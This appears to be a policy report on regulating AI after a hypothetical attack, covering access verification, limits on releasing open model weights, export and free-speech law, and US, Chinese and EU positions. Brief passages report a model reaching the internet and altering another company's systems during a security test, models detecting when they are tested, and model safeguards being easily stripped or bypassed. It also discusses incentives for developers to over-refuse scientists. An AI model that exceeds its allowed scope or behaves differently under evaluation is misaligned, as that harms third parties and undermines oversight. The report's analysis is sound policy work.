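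Refusing all 10,000 would cost developers less than checking them. If the law fined developers for missing an attacker but not for turning away a scientist, they would have a reason to refuse too often, just as banks have a reason to drop customers. A standard that also limited wrongful refusals would give developers a reason to check.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate helpful from harmful biology, and that the safest course is to reserve the most advanced help for verified users. Its Fable 5 model already restricts a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, so verification would let some scientists do more than they can now. Verification might also have helped Hugging Face, but only if it had registered before the break-in or had been able to get emergency approval.

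Verification can confirm a person's identity and employer but not their intentions. The researchers in Anthropic's cases had real scientific jobs. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and he would almost certainly have qualified for verified access. A verified-access programme would do more to exclude outsiders than insiders, and it might also exclude independent scientists with no institution to vouch for them.

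### Who decides what is dangerous

Developers currently make most of these decisions. They know their models and can see the conversations, but they may lose a customer each time they refuse. They also lack information that governments have, such as whether a civilian institute secretly works for an army. Officials could supply it, but if they were given a blocking power, they might use it for political reasons or on weak evidence.

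The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are meant to reduce both problems, although each developer would hire its own. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved a model later found to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to be careful, and perhaps also to recommend more restrictions than necessary.

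Developers mostly don't reject federal rules outright, but they want them to replace state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI.

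The group's president, Matt Schruers, has a more practical complaint. He points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A law requiring verified access for scientists could easily create the same conflict.

At the same event, Electronic Privacy Information Center head Alan Butler said that Congress should match the strongest protections in state law. Privacy advocates can therefore support binding rules on AI and still object to requiring logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and mandatory logs would keep those conversations where hackers or a future government could get them. A law could limit the danger by requiring longer retention only for conversations that a filter flags.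 But an investigator who later learned a suspect's name would then have no record of the conversations the filter missed.

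## Legal limits on releasing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce refusals, filters or account checks, so a legal limit has to apply before publication, or to the websites and companies that distribute the files. No US federal law restricts the publication of weights, and the EU regulates it only in part. The possible limits range from compulsory tests to an outright ban. US courts might strike down the stricter ones, and even a ban they upheld would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

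### From compulsory tests to a ban

| Limit | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How a government would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers | A plan to publish a model above a set size or capability | Fines for publishing without a test report |
| Delayed or staged release | Developers | Test results that show a serious danger | Fines for publishing before the regulator agrees |
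| Verified users only | Developers and approved users | High capability in a dangerous field, such as virology | Licences, and prosecution of users who leak the weights |
| Liability | Developers, and perhaps people who alter a model | An attack that the model helped with | Lawsuits by victims or the state |
| Duties on hosts | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies | An official notice that a model is prohibited | Fines and orders to remove files |
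| Export control of publication | Anyone who falls under US export law | The model's place on the control list | Civil and criminal penalties for publishing without a licence |
| Ban above a threshold | Developers, hosts and possibly users | Tested capability or training compute | Any of the above |

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the version the developer ships reveals little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) therefore advises developers to measure the capabilities a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Few developers evaluate their models in ways suited to open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026)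 reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

In 2025 OpenAI ran a worst-case test of its open-weight model gpt-oss. It delayed the release, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, and published the weights after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A legal duty could have held all three companies to the same standard. That standard would need to be better than "no worse than existing models", since each release can look acceptable compared with the last one while the total danger keeps growing.

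The US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) finds this hard to justify. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently have exempted that version from review.

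Delaying a release gives others time to prepare. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after selected security partners had examined the model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this as good practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but if their findings are roughly right, the two-week delay did little to make the safeguards effective.

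Delay is most useful if defenders can repair something in the meantime. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. In biology, a delay of a few months would help much less, because nobody can patch the human immune system against a range of possible viruses.

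Limiting downloads to verified users would let a virologist have the weights while keeping them from the public. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biological tasks, suggests reserving some of the most dual-use skills for accredited researchers. But a single leak makes the weights public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Developers could in principle lock a model to particular hardware or encrypt it, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that one promising form of encryption can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion.

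Liability would let developers decide whether to release model weights but make them pay if the release led to harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) objects that such a standard burdens open-weight developers more, because they can neither see nor control what others do with their models. Victims would also struggle to show which model the attacker had used, often without any logs, and to collect damages from a developer that might have no assets in their country. It is also unsettled who would be responsible if a third party had modified the model before the attack.

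Hosts are easier to find, because most people get weights from a few large sites, such as Hugging Face, and anyone without enough hardware also needs a cloud company to run them. Z.ai's licence already requires some companies that offer its model as a service to pass a security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. A law could impose the same kind of duty for every dangerous model. But Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, including thousands with their safeguards deliberately removed, and Casper and colleagues note that such sites already struggle to find models that break the sites' rules. Researchers have developed methods for tracing a modified model to its original, which would help.

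### Thresholds based on compute and on capability

Every limit except liability and a total ban needs a rule for deciding which models are dangerous enough to restrict. Current laws mostly use the amount of computation used in training. Developers can estimate this amount before training, and outsiders can roughly check it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of weights active at any one time and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

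Training compute is a poor guide to a model's danger. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, the large open-weight model it published in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek published V3, which has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, implying about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of Meta's total, yet in DeepSeek's own tests V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most tasks. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered Llama 3.1 but not V3.

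GLM-5.3 may also fall below the threshold. It has about 40 billion active weights, so its main training run would have needed about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, and ten times as many to reach California's 10²⁶. Later stages of training add to the total, but probably not enough to reach 10²⁶. According to Fasano and colleagues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation nevertheless considers it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

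A capability threshold would apply to what a model can do, such as how often it succeeds in building a working cyberattack. Capability is closer to what governments care about, but test results come only after the developer has paid for the training, and they depend on how hard the testers try. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In biology, Steph Guerra of RAND points out that it is very hard to test a model's contribution to a whole attack, so testers have to rely on testing parts of it.

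The exact legal limit can also be arbitrary. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on a part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). A limit of 13% would allow GLM-5.3 and forbid Mythos Preview, although the difference between them could easily be chance.

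Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. A low compute threshold could be used to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results could then be used to determine which of them may publish the weights. De Gregorio recommends a similar approach, so that the law doesn't restrict harmless but inefficient models or miss dangerous efficient ones. Tse and colleagues add that the capability threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no filter or account check will stop misuse that an open model's training fails to prevent.

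In the weeks after an attack, a government would probably use training compute alone to decide which model weights to restrict. Legislators can write a compute threshold into a bill quickly, whereas a capability threshold needs agreed tests and an office with the staff to run them.

### What export law says about published files

US export regulations don't apply to published software or information, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. Export controls therefore stop applying to model weights as soon as they are published in an ordinary open-weight release, and anyone may then send a copy to anyone else.

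The Biden administration left this exclusion in place when it put model weights on the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights, because BIS judged that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. As open models improved, the rule would have controlled fewer closed ones, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

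But Commerce can narrow the exclusion, as it has before. Since 2020 the regulations have covered files that are ready for a 3D printer to make a gun's frame or receiver, even if their owner posts them online. BIS could add powerful model weights to this exception by interim rule, perhaps within days of an attack. Anyone who wanted to publish such a model would then need a licence, and because a file on the internet is available in every country, BIS could grant one only if it was willing to let everyone have the model.

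The comparison with gun files is imperfect in a way that would matter a good deal in court. A file for a gun part has one purpose, while almost everyone who downloads a language model wants it for something lawful.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which means the ruling is not binding. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing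 took place.

Later courts were more cautious. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said the government may still have good reason to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection.

No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The judges in *Bernstein* considered source code expression because programmers write it and read one another's. They expressly left open whether the same is true of compiled code, which only machines normally read. Weights look more like compiled code, because nobody composes the hundreds of billions of numbers in a large model or reads them for their meaning. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work and publish them to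 share results.

If weights are speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. They have occasionally made an exception for weapons. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A court might well allow a restraint on releasing weights after a mass-casualty attack, but the government could again have to drop its case if a foreign website offered the model.

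If a court treated weights mainly as a tool, the government would still have to show that its rule served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The ruling would depend partly on whether a ban would work in practice. A developer's lawyers would argue that a ban achieves nothing when anyone can get an equivalent model from abroad, and the judges might agree.

Legal duties on companies that host foreign models seem easier to defend in court. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress could pass a similar law for foreign models that fail a safety test. A law that prohibited an American university from publishing its own model would be harder to defend.

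### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. De Gregorio pointed out in 2025 that "free and open-source" was ambiguous. Requiring developers to release their training data would disqualify Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek's, while requiring only the weights might leave some risky models without scrutiny. The European Commission's guidelines, published that July, required a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share the model, but did not require the release of training data. GLM-5.3's licence probably doesn't meet that condition because it includes a security review for large hosts.

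Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. The Act applies whenever a model becomes available in the EU, so a developer anywhere in the world can become subject to it by uploading a model to Hugging Face. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a closed model, users would lose access. For an open-weight model, the order could stop the developer and European hosts from offering further downloads, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

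### What a ban would leave in circulation

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, because it had made the model excessively flattering. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month. Copies of weights are also easy to move. At eight bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 744 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

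How much a ban could still achieve depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag at four months (cited in *BioTIER*, 2026), and that July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. The lag used to be longer. Epoch's 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). GLM-5.3 fits the newer figures, since it roughly matched Mythos Preview in the Chrome tests and Z.ai published it about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

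Suppose an attack took place on 1 December 2026 and a ban on new open-weight releases took effect the same day. The table shows which closed models the best available open-weight model would match if the lag stayed at four months.

| Ban | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Closed models of August 2026 | Closed models of August 2027 |
| Every country enforces it | Closed models of August 2026 | Closed models of August 2026 |
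| Only the United States enforces it | Closed models of August 2026 | Closed models of about August 2027, if Chinese developers keep up their pace |

The ban would change nothing on its first day, but after a year, if every country enforced it, it would have kept a year of progress out of public hands. The lag of open models behind closed ones affects only how advanced the models already in circulation are, not how much progress the ban withholds. Those models would include GLM-5.3 whatever the lag, and if the lag is seven months, the upper estimate for cyber tasks, they would match the closed models of May 2026.

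A year of progress could matter a lot at the present speed, but attackers' capabilities would still improve. People could keep retraining the existing models and connecting them to better software tools, so the best open-weight systems of December 2027 would be somewhat stronger than the table suggests. Hardware would also get cheaper. According to KIberblick, even a heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal home computer has, though a single rented server with eight H100 chips has nearly three times that.

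An American ban on its own would do little to keep open-weight models out of the country, because Chinese developers publish the strongest ones. It would stop American companies from publishing theirs and American hosts from distributing Chinese ones. MacCarthy, who supports banning models that fail a safety assessment, thinks this would still be worthwhile. He argues that attackers would need a platform to download a model from or a cloud company to run it on, and that American law can reach many of these. He compares the result to bans on guns and child pornography, which people break but which still make both harder to get. The comparison works for casual users but is weaker for a terrorist group, which needs only one copy and could get it from a foreign site or from someone who has it on a hard drive. MacCarthy accepts that services outside American jurisdiction are the main gap and wants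 an agreement with China to close it.

The effect of a ban on releasing model weights would depend heavily on the kind of model used in the attack. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, its weights would already be in circulation, and a ban would leave them available to anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. A ban would do much more after an attack with a new closed model. If the developer had released that model a month earlier, open-weight equivalents would probably be about three months away, and a ban that all the leading countries enforced could keep them from appearing. The case for acting fast is strongest in this situation, even though open-weight developers would have done nothing wrong.

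Some people would wait for an attack before restricting anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that campaigning for a ban now would use up political support and fail. The post predicts that AI will make attackers twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first. It also predicts that the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything" if an AI-assisted anthrax mailing killed even two people.

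That prediction looks too confident after the bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, which involved chatbots and led to no federal law on AI models. Waiting also assumes that a ban would still work when it came, but it would come too late if models capable of helping with a far worse attack were already public by the time of the small one. The post acknowledges a related danger, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that a small attack may not happen first, but considers this unlikely.

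### Safeguards that survive release

Limits on release matter more because developers can't yet build safeguards that nobody can remove. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found their capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was, in her words, "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable people. People without the skill can use versions that others have published with the safeguards already removed.

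RAND's finding is about access to a model that will answer, and it doesn't show that the answers would be enough to carry out an attack. MacCarthy mentions that an altered Chinese model answered a researcher who asked how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, but doesn't say whether the answer was correct.

Researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards resist tampering. The inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Even resistance to thousands of steps might not be much of a barrier, since that much retraining can be quick and cheap. Methods that hold out longer tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Guerra is unsure whether anyone will ever build a tamper-resistant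 model.

Developers have had more success leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering out texts related to biological threats took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and made the model much more resistant to retraining, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers, however, found that one version of filtering didn't work for gpt-oss. A model without dangerous knowledge can still use any information its user provides.

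Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole area of science. It is much less promising for cyber skills, because a model that can find flaws to repair can also find ones to exploit. A law could require developers to filter biological data before they train a model they intend to publish, and officials could check the result by having testers try to restore the knowledge. The rule would have to take effect before training starts, so a government that adopted it after an attack would not benefit until the next generation of models.

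### What defenders and researchers would lose

When closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, the company ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on its own servers. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, argues in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA that governments should assume sophisticated attackers will get capable models regardless, and should ensure that defenders have them too. Fasano and colleagues regard GLM-5.3 as a serious danger but accept that it can also help people secure their systems.

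Verified access to a closed model could serve some of these defenders, but they would have to send details of a break-in to an outside company. A hospital or bank may not want to do that, or may not be allowed to.

Independent researchers would lose more. Some research on how models reason requires access to the weights, and when DeepSeek published its R1 model, outsiders could study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Without such releases, most of what the public knew about advanced models would come from the companies selling them. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed wider participation in research and less concentrated market control among the benefits of open weights. Astral Codex Ten adds that only a model on your own computer is truly yours, since a company can change or withdraw any other model whenever it likes.

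A government would have to weigh these losses against the extra danger that open weights add beyond search engines, textbooks and models already in circulation. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the size of that extra danger as an open question, and warns that indiscriminate limits would also hold back vaccines, diagnostics and disease monitoring. Guerra likewise favours managed access over blanket prohibitions.

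The balance between the benefits and harms of limiting release is probably different for biology and for cyberattacks. Defenders of computer networks need nearly the same skills as attackers, so withholding a strong cyber model hurts both. Very few people need a model that can help make a virus more dangerous, and most of them work at institutions that could vouch for them. A limit on only that kind of biological knowledge would hinder researchers much less than a general ban on powerful open-weight models, and developers might still be able to publish a model's weights if they filtered that knowledge out of its training data.

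## What the United States, China and the European Union would accept

A limit on releasing weights has to cover the few countries that produce the strongest models, because weights published in one country are available in all of them. American companies build most of the leading closed models, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight ones. American companies also design the most advanced AI chips and run the largest clouds. The European Union has fewer strong developers, but most developers want to sell in its market, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A limit enforced by all three governments would cover nearly every powerful model, but without China it would miss most of the open-weight ones.

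Customer checks depend less on agreement because the United States can impose some of them abroad by itself, as it did with the November 2026 rule on remote access. It has much less power over a Chinese cloud company that uses Chinese chips.

The table gives each government's likeliest position in December 2026, before any attack.

| Measure | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
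| Customer checks | Accepts them for foreigners and uses them against China | Verifies users at home, but opposes American checks aimed at Chinese companies | Would probably accept them, since they would fall mostly on American clouds |
| Mandatory safeguards | The president prefers voluntary promises, while many in Congress want legal duties | Already has them, with a strong emphasis on political content | Already has them |
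| Limits on releasing weights | Would restrict Chinese models at home and promote American ones | Undecided | Accepts conditions on the most powerful models, but France would resist a ban that hit its own developer |
| Extending Resolution 1540 | Distrusts international regulation of AI | Favours a role for the United Nations in principle | Probably in favour |

### China

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model. The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source.

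Graham Webster, who writes about Chinese technology policy, thinks that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them. Some observers concluded that China had decided to keep publishing open-weight models whatever the risks. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's speech also called for "security and controllability", and that its phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

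Chinese officials' actions that summer support him. Eight days before Kimi K3 came out, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that the Chinese government had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, Commerce Ministry officials asked whether the limits should cover open-weight models as well as closed ones. They also considered making it a national security offence to steal or leak AI technology.

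These officials seem to have been thinking more about rival states than about terrorists. They wanted to keep Chinese technology from leaving the country, and they worried that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws that someone might use against China. Their motive might make little difference to an attacker abroad. If China stopped foreigners from downloading its best new models, its developers could no longer post the weights on an open website, and terrorists would lose access along with everyone else. But the government does not appear to have imposed such a limit, since Z.ai, which took part in the talks, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

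China would lose a lot if its developers stopped publishing model weights. Publishing brings its start-ups attention from investors and skilled staff, and people who use Alibaba's open models may later buy its cloud services. Webster adds that Chinese companies lack enough advanced chips to serve all their users while training new models. When a developer publishes its weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models also help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, which strengthens the country's lead in manufacturing.

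Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the police can already trace most attempts to organise online. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead to one. When he wrote in mid-August, he could cite a US–UK government analysis that rated the cyberattack skills of recent top Chinese models well behind those of the leading models. GLM-5.3's weights came out eleven days later. That model roughly matched Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests, so the analysis is now less reassuring.

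China has far fewer doubts about controlling AI services. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must act against users who break the law. It must also keep records and report these users to the authorities, a reporting duty that goes beyond the laws of California and the EU. People in China already have to verify their identity at several points to get online, so customer checks would be nothing new. So China would probably accept both kinds of rule as long as its own officials enforced them. It would be less likely to accept foreign inspectors, especially if they asked how a model handles political questions.

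### The United States

Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) His main answer to calls for regulation has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promises would not be fined, though it would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

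His position may be softening. After meeting Xi in November, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. His administration has also used compulsion when it saw a particular danger, first against Anthropic in June and then against Chinese users of foreign data centres. It seems to object much more to permanent duties for American companies than to emergency orders or controls on China. After an attack, it would probably try emergency orders or controls on China first.

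From January, Congress will be more willing to write permanent duties into law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the Democrats cannot override a veto alone. If everyone voted, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even an ordinary bill needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster. An attack with many victims might win over enough members, though the first opportunity could come from the AI safety caucus that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed in November. The caucus plans to assess the causes of serious AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

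Republicans and Democrats already agree on restricting chips for China, and leaders of both parties support adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one of four proposals that lawmakers circulated for the bill in November, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Like the November rule, it would do little to stop a terrorist who needs only one server.

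American politicians show little interest in stopping their companies from publishing model weights. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A few members of Congress want much broader limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development, which would cover both open and closed models.

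### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and launching a national effort to build American open-weight models.

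The report makes a security case and a competition case. The security case is that Chinese models are becoming more capable and might do harmful things that ordinary tests would miss. The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of them. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the security case "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution wherever a model comes from. The evidence for a hidden danger is thin, but the lack of a known incident doesn't prove that Chinese models are safe, and a government has good reason to be stricter about its own networks than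 about a food delivery company's.

The competition case is much stronger. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies pay to use them over the internet. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, went to open-weight models, measured in tokens, and most of those models were Chinese. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most companies, but its figures leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines. Uren concludes that the bigger risk is American dependence on China, and that the best remedy is a good American alternative.

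Neither case has much to do with terrorism. An independent board to investigate serious cyber incidents involving AI is the recommendation that would matter most after an AI-enabled attack, but it has received less attention. Such a board might establish sooner than a court whether a model had made a difference.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a wider ban could conflict with the First Amendment, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says it would harm start-ups that rely on Chinese models. Both prefer rules that discourage government contractors from using Chinese models. Congress has not enacted any of the 12 recommendations, and Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships when Democrats take over the House.

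### The European Union

The EU needs no new law to impose safeguards, because the Commission can already order developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks or leave the EU market. After an attack, the EU would probably accept stricter safeguards and some conditions on release. Its main weakness is that the models most likely to worry it come from the United States and China. The Commission can fine a foreign developer that does business in Europe, but it has little leverage over one with no European income.

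France has the most reason of any member state to resist a strict limit on weights. Its leading AI developer, Mistral, made its name by publishing the weights of its models, and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, is one of Mistral's investors. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final law imposed binding duties, but lighter ones for most open-source models.

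France could do something similar after an attack, though it would need allies. Blocking most EU laws in the Council, where national governments vote, takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have enough people but would need a fourth country. France might accept a limit set above the level of Mistral's best models. Such a limit would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies.

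Other European governments may have their own reasons to want open weights. When the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, European customers lost both models overnight, which could not have happened with weights they had downloaded. European officials who worry about depending on American companies may therefore be less keen on a ban on open weights than the EU's general preference for regulation would suggest.

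In an emergency, national governments would probably act before the Commission, because they control the police and remain responsible for national security. They could block a chatbot or raid a hosting provider within days, but the 27 governments might make different decisions.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

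In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the talks to lead the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

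Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

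By early December, the known results were an alert channel without a public procedure, a spoken understanding about military AI, and a promise to do more. None of these limits the release of model weights. The planned exchange on testing may be the most useful part, because two governments can't agree to restrict models above a certain level of danger until they agree how to measure that danger. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

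Disputes over chips could easily upset the talks. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

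### Why neither side wants to stop alone

Suppose two countries each choose whether to keep publishing the weights of powerful models. If only one continues, it gains 3 points in customers and influence, and the other loses 3. Each country's releases also subtract 1 point from both countries for expected harm from attackers, who can download the files anywhere. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why agreement is difficult. Each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

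| | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | US 0, China 0 | US −4, China +2 |
| **United States continues** | US +2, China −4 | US −2, China −2 |

The United States and China would both rather stop together (a payoff of 0 each) than continue together (−2 each). But if China stops, the United States gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If China continues, the United States loses 2 by continuing and 4 by stopping. So the United States does better by continuing whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both continue, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

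Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make a promise worth keeping. A country that broke the agreement would gain 2 points at first, but if the other country then resumed publishing, the one that cheated would lose 2 points in every later round. Cheating would also be easier to notice than under most arms agreements, because a developer can't publish a model in secret. But somebody could upload the weights anonymously, and the government could deny responsibility.

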